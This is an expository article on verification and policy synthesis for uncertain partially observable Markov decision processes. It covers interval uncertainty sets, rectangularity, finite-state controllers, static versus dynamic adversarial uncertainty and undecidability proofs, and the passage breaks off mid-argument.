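# Verification and Policy Synthesis for Uncertain Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes

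## What is an uncertain POMDP, and what counts as a solution?

An uncertain partially observable Markov decision process, or uncertain POMDP, models an agent that cannot see the full state of its world and whose designer does not know the exact probabilities that govern that world. A typical example is an agent with a sensor whose error rate is not known precisely. Much of the literature calls this model a "robust POMDP". Researchers have applied it to problems such as aircraft collision avoidance and spacecraft motion planning.

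*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks, verification and synthesis, for autonomous systems in general. Verification checks whether a system under a given control strategy meets a stated requirement. Synthesis looks for a strategy that meets the requirement, or for evidence that none exists. For an uncertain POMDP, the answer to either task has to hold under every set of probabilities that the model allows.

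A robot has to get past an obstacle in a corridor. The obstacle is on the left or the right, with probability 1/2 each, and does not move. The robot can look as often as it likes without penalty before it chooses a side, and it then either gets through or hits the obstacle. Each look independently shows the correct side with probability q, and the designer knows only that q is between 0.7 and 0.9. The designer has to choose a rule for when the robot stops looking and which side it takes, and the rule has to work for every q in that range. Robohub's *learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* uses a similar example, in which a robot must cope with a rock whose position it does not know.

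### From visible states to beliefs

The simplest model that uncertain POMDPs build on is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set S of states, one of them initial, a finite set A of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. For each state s and action a, P gives a probability distribution over the next state, regardless of what happened earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For many objectives, some table that assigns one action to each state is optimal. If the robot could see the obstacle, its table would have two useful rows, one for passing right when the obstacle is on the left and one for passing left when it is on the right.

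In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the policy cannot observe the state directly. The model adds a finite set Z of observations and an observation function O, where O(s, z) is the probability of observing z in state s. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP policy chooses actions based on the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far, so it treats two situations with the same history the same way even if their true states differ.

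Histories grow without limit, but when the probabilities are exact there is a way to compress them. A belief is a probability distribution over the states, given the history. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σ_s b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum is the probability of arriving in s′, the factor O(s′, z) is the probability of observing z in s′, and the denominator is the total probability of observing z, which makes the new belief add up to one. Suppose that q is exactly 0.8 and the robot begins with a belief of 0.5 that the obstacle is on the left. One reading of "left" raises this to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941. If the second reading had been "right", the belief would have dropped back to 0.5. The belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future,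 so a policy based only on the belief can do as well as one that uses the full history.

### Probabilities known only within a set

A standard POMDP requires exact probabilities. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes this requirement as unrealistic when the probabilities come from historical data, sensors of limited precision or experts who are unsure. *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, 2026) adds that optimal policies and their values can be highly sensitive to small changes in the probabilities.

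Data rarely determine a probability exactly, but they can be used to estimate a range for it. Suppose engineers test the robot's sensor 185 times and it reports the correct side 148 times, a rate of 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then places q, the probability of a correct reading, between 0.7 and 0.9 with at least 95 per cent confidence. More tests would narrow this range by reducing the uncertainty about q (epistemic uncertainty), but no number of tests would remove the randomness of individual readings (aleatoric uncertainty).

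Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, give the formal definition that most suits this case. An uncertain POMDP is a tuple

M = (S, s_I, A, 𝕀, 𝒫, Z, O, R)

where S, A, Z and R are the states, actions, observations and rewards as before, s_I is the initial state and 𝕀 is a set of probability intervals. The uncertain transition function 𝒫 assigns an interval to each triple of state, action and next state, in place of a number. The uncertain observation function O does the same for each pair of state and observation. An ordinary transition function P belongs to 𝒫 if every P(s, a, s′) lies in its interval and the probabilities for each state and action add up to one. Fixing one such P gives an ordinary POMDP, so the uncertain POMDP stands for a whole family of them, usually an infinite one. If every interval has shrunk to a point, only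 one member is left, the nominal model.

The family of admissible probabilities is the uncertainty set, and separate lower and upper bounds are only one way to describe it. With such interval uncertainty, the probabilities must still add up to one, so they can't be chosen independently. If a look at the obstacle is correct with probability in [0.7, 0.9] and wrong with probability in [0.1, 0.3], choosing 0.7 for a correct look means choosing 0.3 for a wrong one. All these constraints are linear, so, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes for the fully observable case, the admissible distributions for each state and action form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body with finitely many corners. This matters for computation because a linear quantity over a polytope takes its worst value at a corner.

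Suilen and colleagues describe two other shapes of uncertainty set. An L1 set bounds the sum of absolute differences from an estimated distribution, rather than bounding each probability separately. A multi-environment model has a finite list of candidate transition functions, one of which is true. Parametric uncertainty instead writes the probabilities as expressions in shared unknown parameters, such as q for a correct reading and 1 − q for a wrong one, so changing one parameter changes every probability that contains it.

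The idea is older for visible states than for hidden ones. Suilen and colleagues trace it at least to interval Markov chains in formal verification and bounded-parameter MDPs in artificial intelligence. Accounts of its origin for hidden states differ slightly. Cubuktepe and colleagues cite Burns and Brock (2007) for uncertain POMDPs, while Suilen begins the timeline of robust POMDPs with Osogami's *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (2015), which seeks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward when the parameters lie in a given region. In operations research, Rasouli and Saghafian used the name "robust POMDPs" for POMDPs with ambiguous transition probabilities in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018).

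### Rectangularity

It is convenient to imagine an opponent, by convention "nature", who picks the probabilities from the uncertainty set so as to hurt the agent. Rectangularity is the assumption that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for another. In symbols, the uncertainty set 𝒰 is a product of smaller sets, one for each pair:

𝒰 = ×_(s,a) 𝒰_(s,a)

Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which the agent can choose action a or b in state 0 but only a in state 2. Each of these three state-action pairs has one uncertain probability. In the first uncertainty set, each probability can independently take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, so the set is rectangular. In the second, the probability for b in state 0 must be twice the probability for a in state 0. This makes the two actions dependent but keeps the states independent, a weaker property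 called s-rectangularity. In the last set, the probability for a in state 2 must also equal the probability for a in state 0, so the states are dependent too.

Most solution methods assume the full, state-action form of rectangularity for computational reasons. According to the survey, when states are visible, uncertainty sets are convex and rewards are discounted, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time under rectangularity and is NP-hard in general without it.

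The assumption is often false. The obstacle robot has one sensor, with the same q whether the obstacle is on the left or on the right, but a rectangular model lets nature pick 0.7 in one case and 0.9 in the other. A guarantee from the rectangular model still holds under the real dependency, because dropping a dependency only enlarges the uncertainty set, and the worst case over a larger set is at least as bad. The guarantee may be pessimistic, though. For a drone in a steady wind, the pessimism could be substantial, because wind that slows the outward flight speeds the return, but a rectangular model lets nature slow both. For the obstacle robot there is no pessimism, because a less reliable reading is worse in every state and nature would pick 0.7 everywhere anyway.

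### Transitions that no choice may remove

Cubuktepe and colleagues also require each transition interval either to have a lower bound above zero or to be exactly [0, 0]. Each transition then exists in all admissible models or in none. This makes the uncertainty set "graph-preserving", meaning that all admissible models have the same graph of which states can lead to which. An interval of [0.7, 1] for a correct reading would break the rule, because q = 1 removes the transition to a wrong reading.

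If every model has the same graph, an algorithm can answer questions about the graph once for all models, such as which states can reach the goal. If a transition could vanish, a state might reach the goal with certainty under one choice of probabilities and never under another, even if the two choices differed only slightly. Some solution methods make this assumption, but the definition of an uncertain POMDP does not require it. For instance, *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) allows any polytope of distributions, including those with zero probabilities.

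### Moving uncertain observations into the transitions

Intervals on both transitions and observations complicate algorithms, so most papers assume that the observation is a fixed function of the state. This assumption loses no generality, because a model with uncertain observations can be converted to that form. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the conversion for uncertain POMDPs. Each new state is a pair (s, z) of an old state and the observation that came with it. The probability of moving to (s′, z′) is the old probability of moving to s′ and then observing z′. The new observation function returns z, and rewards do not depend on z.

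For the obstacle robot, this gives six states that pair the obstacle's side with the latest reading ("none yet", "left" or "right"), plus two states for "through" and "collision". An extra initial state leads to each of the two "none yet" states with probability 1/2. If the obstacle is on the left, looking leads to (left, "left") with probability in [0.7, 0.9] and to (left, "right") with probability in [0.1, 0.3]. The sensor's unreliability is now modelled in the transitions, and each state determines what the robot observes.

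The conversion introduces two complications. When both the movement and the reading are uncertain, the new probability is the product of their probabilities. A movement probability in [0.4, 0.6] and a reading probability in [0.7, 0.9] give products between 0.28 and 0.54, but an algorithm that lets each product vary independently within its interval ignores the factors they share. The conversion also makes several copies of each old state. In Bovy and colleagues' version, the copies share the same unknown variables, so the new model is equivalent to the old one. Imposing rectangularity afterwards lets nature choose separately in each copy. Both simplifications enlarge the uncertainty set, so their results are conservative.

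### Specifications and controllers

A specification states what the agent has to achieve. A reachability specification requires the agent to reach a set G of goal states with at least a given probability, and a safety specification bounds the probability of ever entering a bad state. Many robotics tasks combine the two, including that of the obstacle robot, which must get through without colliding. Cubuktepe and colleagues work with expected reward, writing E≥κ(◇G) for the requirement that the expected reward before reaching G be at least κ. Reachability is a special case in which the only reward is 1 for ending in the right place. For brevity, they also require every policy to reach G eventually. A robot that could keep looking forever would violate this requirement unless it had to pass with some positive probability at each step. Temporal logic can express richer requirements, such as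 visiting a charging station again and again while never entering a stairwell.

Most policies in this field are finite-state controllers. Galesloot and colleagues define one as a tuple (N, n₀, δ, η), where N is a finite set of memory nodes and n₀ is the starting node. The action function δ takes the current node and observation and returns a distribution over actions. The update function η takes the same two inputs and returns the next node. In some papers, the update can also be random or depend on the action. A controller with a single node is memoryless, which means it reacts only to the latest observation. In the 1996 report version of their paper, Kaelbling and colleagues already showed how to extract a finite-memory controller from the solution of a POMDP in some cases.

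Finite-state controllers are particularly attractive when probabilities are uncertain, because they run on observations alone and do not need a belief. If q can be anywhere in [0.7, 0.9], two readings of "left" justify any belief from 0.845 to 0.988, so the robot has no single belief to act on. A finite-state controller's behaviour is well defined whatever the probabilities are.

A controller σ robustly satisfies a specification φ if φ holds under σ for every admissible P. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) has the compact form for visible states:

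(M, σ) ⊨_rob φ if (M, σ, P) ⊨ φ for all P ∈ 𝒫

The robust value of a controller σ is its worst success probability or expected reward over the uncertainty set. If V(σ, P) is the value of σ under probabilities P, then its robust value is inf_P V(σ, P), and the optimal robust value over all controllers is sup_σ inf_P V(σ, P). For costs, the worst case is the largest value, so inf and sup swap. These formulas assume that P stays fixed for the whole run. Letting nature choose P again at every step is a different assumption, and it can change these values when the state is hidden.

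The order of sup and inf matters. A single controller has to work for every P, so the designer cannot learn the true q before choosing the controller. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose operator can choose a policy to suit the weather if it is known before take-off, but otherwise needs one policy for all weather conditions. They also warn that work on parametric MDPs usually addresses a different question, which is whether some parameter value makes every policy meet the specification.

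### The obstacle in numbers

A natural rule for the robot is to keep looking until one side leads by k readings and then pass on the other side. The robot only has to remember the current lead, which runs from −(k−1) to k−1 before the deciding reading, so the controller has 2k−1 nodes. For k = 1, there is one node, and the robot looks once and passes on the side opposite the reading. For k = 2, there are three nodes: "level", "left ahead by one" and "right ahead by one". In the node "left ahead by one", a reading of "left" triggers the pass on the right, and a reading of "right" returns the controller to "level".

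The success probability for k = 2 follows from taking the readings in pairs. Both are correct with probability q², and the robot passes safely. Both are wrong with probability (1−q)², and it collides. A split pair returns the lead to zero and the robot starts again. Split pairs cost nothing but time, so the chance of success is q²/(q² + (1−q)²). For general k, take any sequence of readings that ends with the true side ahead by k and reverse every reading in it. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong side ahead by k, and its probability is ((1−q)/q)^k times that of the original. Success and failure therefore stand in the ratio q^k to (1−q)^k, and since the robot stops eventually with probability 1,

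Pr(success) = q^k / (q^k + (1−q)^k)

| Lead k | Memory nodes | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.845 | 0.941 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

The formula's value increases with q, so the worst admissible case is always q = 0.7, and the column for 0.7 gives the robust values. Suppose the specification requires a success probability of at least 0.9. A designer who assumes that q is exactly the midpoint, 0.8, would choose k = 2 and expect a success probability of 0.941. Over the whole interval, that controller guarantees only 0.845 and fails the specification. The controller with k = 3 guarantees 0.927 and satisfies the specification robustly, but it needs two more memory nodes.

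The guarantee applies only when the sensor's true reliability lies within the assumed interval. If the true reliability were 0.65, the controller with k = 2 would succeed with probability 0.775, below its guaranteed 0.845, even though the mathematics was correct. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out more generally that provable guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) also notes that robust planning requires the uncertainty set as an input.

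Giving this robot more memory by increasing k always raises its guaranteed success probability, which approaches 1 without reaching it, so no finite controller is optimal. No policy of any kind attains 1, because any finite run of readings could have come from an obstacle on either side. Latha and colleagues call an objective "almost-sure" if some single strategy achieves it with probability 1 against every choice by nature, and "limit-sure" if for every ε > 0 some strategy achieves it with probability at least 1 − ε. Getting past the obstacle is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

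If a solution had to be an optimal controller, even this toy problem would therefore have none. The literature uses two weaker definitions. Cubuktepe and colleagues fix a threshold and ask for a finite-state controller that robustly satisfies it. With a threshold of 0.9, the five-node controller is a solution. Galesloot and colleagues set no threshold and look for the finite-state controller with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best one, but it computes the exact worst-case expected cost of each controller it produces, which bounds that controller's expected cost for every model in the uncertainty set.

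## What does the worst case mean when the state is hidden?

Bovy and colleagues treat an uncertain POMDP as a game in which the agent picks actions to raise the expected reward and nature picks probabilities to lower it. How bad the worst case is depends on whether nature may change the probabilities during a run, whether it picks them before or after the agent picks an action, and how much of the run it can see.

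### A coin with an unknown bias

A coin lands heads with probability p, and a player knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The player flips the coin, looks at the result and bets that the next flip will match.

Suppose that p is the same for both flips. The player wins on two heads or two tails, which happens with probability p² + (1−p)². This probability is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, because any bias makes the two flips more likely to match.

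Now suppose that nature sees the first flip and may choose p again before the second. It chooses 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, so the second flip matches the first with probability 0.1 in both cases. The interval and the betting rule are the same as before, but the guarantee has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1.

To lower the player's chance of winning this far, nature must see the first flip as well as change p. If it can use a different p for each flip but must choose both in advance, its best choice is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The player then wins with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

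The player could instead ignore the first flip and bet on heads or tails at random, with probability 0.5 each. The player then wins with probability 0.5 for every p, so nature gains nothing by changing p. But if nature can see the bet before it chooses p, it can pick the value that makes the bet lose with probability 0.9.

| What nature may do | Guarantee when betting on a match | Guarantee when betting at random |
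|---|---|---|
| Choose one p for both flips | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose a separate p for each flip, in advance | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Choose p again after seeing the first flip | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Choose p again after seeing the first flip and the bet | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Why changing the probabilities makes no difference when states are visible

Garud Iyengar introduced the distinction between static and dynamic uncertainty in *Robust dynamic programming* (2005), for MDPs with visible states. Iyengar proved that both kinds of uncertainty give the same optimal value if the uncertainty set is rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently drew the same distinction at the same time, as Suilen and colleagues recount, and called the two cases "time-stationary" and "time-varying".

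The reason is easiest to see for discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t times its face value, for some γ below 1. The best value that the agent can guarantee from state s under dynamic uncertainty satisfies

V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ · min_(P ∈ 𝒰_(s,a)) Σ_s′ P(s′) · V(s′) ]

The right-hand side depends on the current state but not on how the agent got there, so the agent has a best action for each state and needs no memory. Nature likewise has a worst distribution for each state and action, which is the same at every visit. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, nature can combine these distributions into one admissible transition function. The worst case is therefore the same whether nature fixes the transition function at the start or chooses again at every step.

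A similar result holds for long-run average rewards. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) proves that if the corresponding equation has a solution, an agent without memory can guarantee as high an average reward as an agent with memory, even against a nature that remembers the whole history.

The argument fails once the agent uses memory. The expected future reward then depends on the agent's memory node as well as the state, so the most harmful distribution in a given state can differ from node to node. Nature can switch between these distributions under dynamic uncertainty but must choose one for all nodes under static uncertainty. The optimal value is the same in both cases if the agent sees the state, because it can then act optimally without memory. An agent that cannot see the state generally needs memory, so its optimal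 value can differ between the two.

The coin example does not quite prove this for rectangular models. The payout depends on the first flip, so a model of the bet has to record that flip in its state. A rectangular uncertainty set would then allow one p after heads and another after tails, and nature could fix them at 0.1 and 0.9 from the start. The static guarantee of 0.5 holds only because p is the same in both cases. With hidden states, however, static and dynamic uncertainty can give different values even under full rectangularity.

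### Errors that hurt at one memory node and help at another

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* illustrates this with a rover that can take a short corridor that may contain sand, or a longer, safe route. The rover can cross the sand if the grains are either large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck otherwise. It measures the size of the grains and then their texture, and either measurement can be wrong.

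Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the corridor is impassable. If the rover has correctly measured "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it has wrongly measured "small", the same false reading sends it along the safe route, because small, smooth grains would also be impassable. Under static uncertainty, the texture sensor has the same error rate in both cases, so a high rate harms the rover in the first case and helps it in the second. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can make the error frequent after "large" and rare after "small".

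The obstacle robot's guarantees are the same under both assumptions, because a wrong reading moves its count towards the wrong side at every memory node, so nature always picks q = 0.7. More generally, Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* that considering only a subset of nature's policies is enough to find an optimal agent policy for some uncertain POMDPs.

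Bovy and colleagues put numbers on the difference with a small model that is fully rectangular. In essence, the agent receives one of two signals, "white" or "grey", with probability 1/2 each. After "white", the hidden state is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. After "grey", it is always Y. A hidden random draw then settles which of two actions pays:

- In state X, action a pays 200 with probability p, and otherwise action b pays 100.
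- In state Y, action b pays 200 with probability q, and otherwise action a pays 100.

The agent chooses without seeing the draw, and nature can set p and q anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The optimal value is 66 2/3 under static uncertainty and 65 1/2 under dynamic uncertainty.

In both cases the agent should choose a with probability 1/3 after "white", which makes p irrelevant. After "grey", it should choose a with probability 0.7 under static uncertainty and 2/3 under dynamic uncertainty. With 0.7, a lower q reduces the agent's earnings after "white" and raises them by the same amount after "grey", so nature gains nothing if it must use the same q for both signals. If nature can choose q after the signal, it sets q to 0.1 after "white" and 0.9 after "grey". The policy with 0.7 then earns only 62 2/3, four less than its guarantee under static uncertainty. The policy with 2/3 earns at least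 65 1/2 under either assumption.

### Stickiness

Static and dynamic uncertainty are two ends of a range. Bovy and colleagues describe this range using stickiness, which determines when nature's choices become permanent. A stickiness function takes an uncertain probability, nature's current observation and the agent's action, and returns 1 if the value nature has just chosen must stay fixed from then on. Static uncertainty corresponds to full stickiness, where every value is fixed with nature's first choice, and dynamic uncertainty to zero stickiness, where no value is ever fixed.

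An intermediate rule, observation-based stickiness, fixes a value once nature's observations and the agent's actions indicate that it may have affected a transition. Nature can therefore delay a choice until it might matter, but cannot revise it afterwards. In an extended version of the model with two signals, the optimal value is about 74.03 under full stickiness, 71.90 under observation-based stickiness and 70.85 under zero stickiness.

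### Who moves first

Bovy and colleagues illustrate the order of play with an example that has a single decision and no hidden state. Action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p, and action b gives 300 with probability 1−p, where p is again between 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent moves first, nature sees the action and picks p = 0.1 against a or p = 0.9 against b, so the agent can expect only 30. If nature moves first, the agent can choose each action with probability 1/2 and expect 150 whatever p is. Simultaneous moves give the same result as nature moving first, because the agent never sees what nature has chosen.

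The order matters in this example because both actions depend on the same p, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. In a rectangular model, nature chooses a separate distribution for each action, so it does no worse by committing to the worst one for every action before the agent moves. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) confirms that when states are visible, letting nature choose first doesn't change the one-step equation. The same reasoning applies to hidden states under dynamic uncertainty, since only the distribution for the action the agent takes has any effect.

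Under a weaker form of rectangularity, the value can still depend on when nature chooses the probabilities. Bovy and colleagues construct a static model in which nature's choices are independent across actions but not across states. The value is 40 if nature fixes the probabilities after seeing the agent's first action, and 51 3/7 if it must fix them beforehand.

### What nature sees

In the general definition by Bovy and colleagues, the agent and nature each have private observations and share some public ones. Nature also remembers the agent's past actions and its own past choices. The agent does not see nature's choices, although one earlier method by Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) assumes that the agent sees the past ones.

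Latha, Reji and colleagues distinguish one-sided models, in which only the agent has a limited view of the state, from two-sided models, in which nature's view is limited too. In a two-sided model, nature must supply a distribution for every state it considers possible. The distribution for the true state takes effect without revealing to nature which state that is.

Extra information never weakens nature, because nature can ignore it. A guarantee against a nature that sees everything therefore also holds against one that sees less. In the coin example, the guarantee is 0.1 if nature sees the first flip and 0.18 if it does not.

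### Translation into a stochastic game

Bovy and colleagues make these rules precise by translating every uncertain POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which two players with incomplete views of the state take turns. When the agent moves first, each round works as follows:

1. The game is in a state of the POMDP, together with a record of the probabilities that nature has already fixed.
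2. The agent picks an action on the basis of its own history.
3. Nature sees the action and picks probabilities that agree with the record.
4. The game draws the next state from those probabilities and adds to the record whatever the stickiness function makes permanent.

Policies in the uncertain POMDP and in the game correspond one to one, and corresponding pairs of policies have equal values. The size of the game depends on whether the uncertainty is dynamic or static. Under dynamic uncertainty the record stays empty, so the game for a POMDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |S| + |S|·|A| states. The game has infinitely many states under static uncertainty because each of nature's infinitely many possible first choices leaves a different record.

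Even under dynamic uncertainty, nature has infinitely many options at each turn. Latha, Reji and colleagues reduce them to a finite number when the uncertainty set is a rectangular polytope. Nature picks only among the polytope's corners and reproduces any other point by randomising between them. They also translate games of this kind back into uncertain POMDPs, so results on what algorithms can solve in either model also apply to the other.

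Their translation covers temporal-logic requirements. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) provides one for rewards. It preserves the reward's whole probability distribution, up to a constant factor, as well as its average, so it also works for an agent that cares about risk, such as its average reward in the worst 5 per cent of runs.

### Does the game have an equilibrium?

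A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. For runs of a fixed finite length, Bovy and colleagues prove that the game always has one. Writing π for the agent's policy, θ for nature's and V for the expected reward, they show that

sup_π inf_θ V(π, θ) = inf_θ sup_π V(π, θ)

Standard existence theorems do not apply directly, because nature has infinitely many choices. The proof rewrites the game as a type of convex game that Lopez and Vercher studied in 1986 and shows that it meets their conditions for an equilibrium. The agent therefore has an optimal policy with a definite guaranteed value.

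The equation is consistent with the drone example from the survey by Suilen and colleagues, in which an operator who knows the weather can do better than one who does not. Nature's policy θ can be random, so the agent on the right-hand side knows the lottery from which nature draws the probabilities, but not the result of the draw. For instance, in the extended two-signal model under full stickiness, nature's best policy is a lottery over three settings of p and q.

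Bovy and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues have since shown that one can approximate the discounted value to any precision for dynamic uncertainty and rectangular polytopes, but this does not by itself establish that an equilibrium exists.

The equation also holds for discounted rewards wherever the finite-horizon theorem applies. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, cutting off every run after N steps changes the value of any pair of policies by at most γ^N · R/(1−γ). The cut-off game has a finite horizon, and a step counter in the state can handle the discounting, so the two sides of the equation are equal for that game. In the infinite game, they can therefore differ by at most twice the cut-off error, which shrinks to zero as N grows. An equilibrium also requires each player to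 have a policy that attains this common value rather than only approaching it. Whether such policies exist in general still appears to be an open question.

### Which methods make which assumption

Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier solution methods. Four assume dynamic uncertainty and let the agent move first: those of Osogami (2015), El Chamie and Mostafa (2018), Saghafian (2018), and Nakao, Jiang and Shen. The other two, a method by Suilen, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2020) and its successor by Cubuktepe and colleagues, assume static uncertainty and let nature move first. Saghafian's method is inconsistent because its problem definition has one fixed but unknown model, while its algorithm lets nature choose again at every step.

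More recent work covers both static and dynamic uncertainty. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) and *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) assume static uncertainty and look for one policy that does well in the worst of a finite set of POMDPs. Both papers by Latha and colleagues assume dynamic uncertainty. The rover study analyses both static ("sticky") and dynamic ("non-sticky") uncertainty. Worst-case values computed under different assumptions are not directly comparable, since the same controller can have a lower guarantee under dynamic uncertainty than under static uncertainty.

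### Matching the assumption to the cause

The right assumption depends on why the probabilities are uncertain. Bovy and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with a probability that is unknown but constant, so static uncertainty fits. Wind changes during the flight, so dynamic uncertainty fits. Partial stickiness fits when a town is installing monitors to detect drones in no-fly zones. The probability of detection can change while the town tries out positions, but it is fixed once the monitors are in their final places.

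Sensors can fall into either category. A constant calibration error is static, at least within one run. The rover study mentions two reasons why errors might depend on history: sensing software whose accuracy varies with context, and estimates that build on earlier readings.

Static uncertainty also suits disagreement between experts, one of the motivations for multi-environment models. Suppose one expert says that the coin has p = 0.1, another says 0.9, and one of them is right. Betting that the second flip will match the first wins with probability 0.82 in either case, because the first flip is good evidence of which expert is right. If nature could switch between the two values before every flip, the first flip would be no evidence about the second, and no betting rule could guarantee more than 0.5. The choice between static and dynamic uncertainty can matter much more than the two-signal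 model suggests, because it determines whether the agent can learn the probabilities from its observations.

For wind, dynamic uncertainty is probably too pessimistic. It lets nature pick the worst wind for the drone's current memory, but real wind does not depend on that memory. The assumption better describes an attacker who watches a robot and interferes with its sensor at the worst moments.

Dynamic uncertainty may still be a sensible choice when the cause is unclear. Constant probabilities are a special case of dynamic uncertainty, so a guarantee under dynamic uncertainty also holds under static uncertainty and every degree of stickiness in between. The dynamic case is also faster to compute in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, where its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the upper bound for the static case is exponential. Wrongly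 assuming dynamic uncertainty sacrifices some performance, but a designer who wrongly assumes static uncertainty may rely on a false guarantee.

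## Which of these problems can an algorithm solve at all?

No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability. The problem is undecidable, which means that any program for solving it gives a wrong answer or runs forever on some inputs. Madani, Hanks and Condon first published this result in 1999 and gave the full proof in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003).

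Any problem that is undecidable for ordinary POMDPs is also undecidable for uncertain POMDPs. An interval may have equal ends, such as [0.5, 0.5], so every ordinary POMDP is also an uncertain POMDP, and an algorithm for all uncertain POMDPs would solve all ordinary ones too. This holds for both static and dynamic uncertainty, because an interval with equal ends contains only one value.

The result concerns runs of unlimited length and policies with unlimited memory. Limiting either one makes the problem solvable, though often very slow.

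### From words to policies

The proof starts from probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states, one initial and some accepting. After reading each letter of a word, it moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the letter. The acceptance probability A(w) is the probability that automaton A is in an accepting state after reading the word w. The emptiness problem is to decide, for a given automaton A and threshold c, whether some word w has A(w) ≥ c.

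*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short proof that this problem is undecidable. Its main building block is an automaton that reads binary digits. At each digit, it continues with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it moves permanently to an accepting state if the digit is 1 or a rejecting state if the digit is 0. The string 101 is therefore accepted with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. For any string u, bin(u) denotes this value.

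The proof uses this automaton to encode Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that is known to be undecidable. Each letter stands for a pair of binary strings, and the question is whether some non-empty word spells the same string on both sides. If a stands for (1, 10) and b for (01, 1), the word ab is a solution, because both sides spell 101. The encoding has three steps:

1. Build an automaton A that begins with a fair coin flip. After heads, it passes the left-hand strings to the binary automaton. After tails, it passes the right-hand strings to a copy that accepts where the original rejects and vice versa. If w spells u on the left and v on the right, then A(w) = ½ · bin(u) + ½ · (1 − bin(v)).
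2. This probability is exactly 1/2 when bin(u) = bin(v). Different strings can have the same value, as 1 and 10 do, but writing 01 for every 0 and 11 for every 1 prevents this, because every string then ends in 1. Now A(w) = 1/2 exactly when u = v.
3. Run A alongside an independent copy of itself, and accept if A accepts and the copy rejects. The acceptance probability is A(w) · (1 − A(w)), which equals 1/4 if A(w) = 1/2 and is smaller otherwise.

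An algorithm that could decide whether some non-empty word reaches the threshold of 1/4 would therefore solve Post's puzzle.

The last step is to turn the automaton into a POMDP. The letters become actions, and an extra action, "stop", leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to failure. Stopping before the first letter also counts as failure. Every state gives the same observation, so the agent learns nothing from observing, and a deterministic policy that stops is a word followed by "stop". A randomised policy chooses among such words at random, so its success probability is an average of those words' success probabilities. Some policy therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 1/4 exactly when some non-empty word has an acceptance probability of at least 1/4.

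### Why approximation is no easier

This proof depends on an exact tie at 1/4, but computing an approximate answer is no easier. An automaton's value is the highest acceptance probability that words can reach or approach. No algorithm can tell automata with value 1 from automata with value at most 1/2. Condon and Lipton proved this result in 1989, and Fijalkow gives a streamlined proof.

The argument uses the same arithmetic as the obstacle robot. A hidden coin flip puts the agent in a good state or a bad one. The agent then enters a word w with acceptance probability x. If it is in the good state, it stays there with probability x and otherwise goes back to the start. If it is in the bad state, it stays there with probability 1 − x and otherwise goes back to the start. After entering the word n times, the agent cashes in. It wins from the good state, loses from the bad state and begins a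 new round from the start. Wins and losses stand in the ratio xⁿ to (1−x)ⁿ, so over many rounds the chance of winning approaches

xⁿ / (xⁿ + (1−x)ⁿ)

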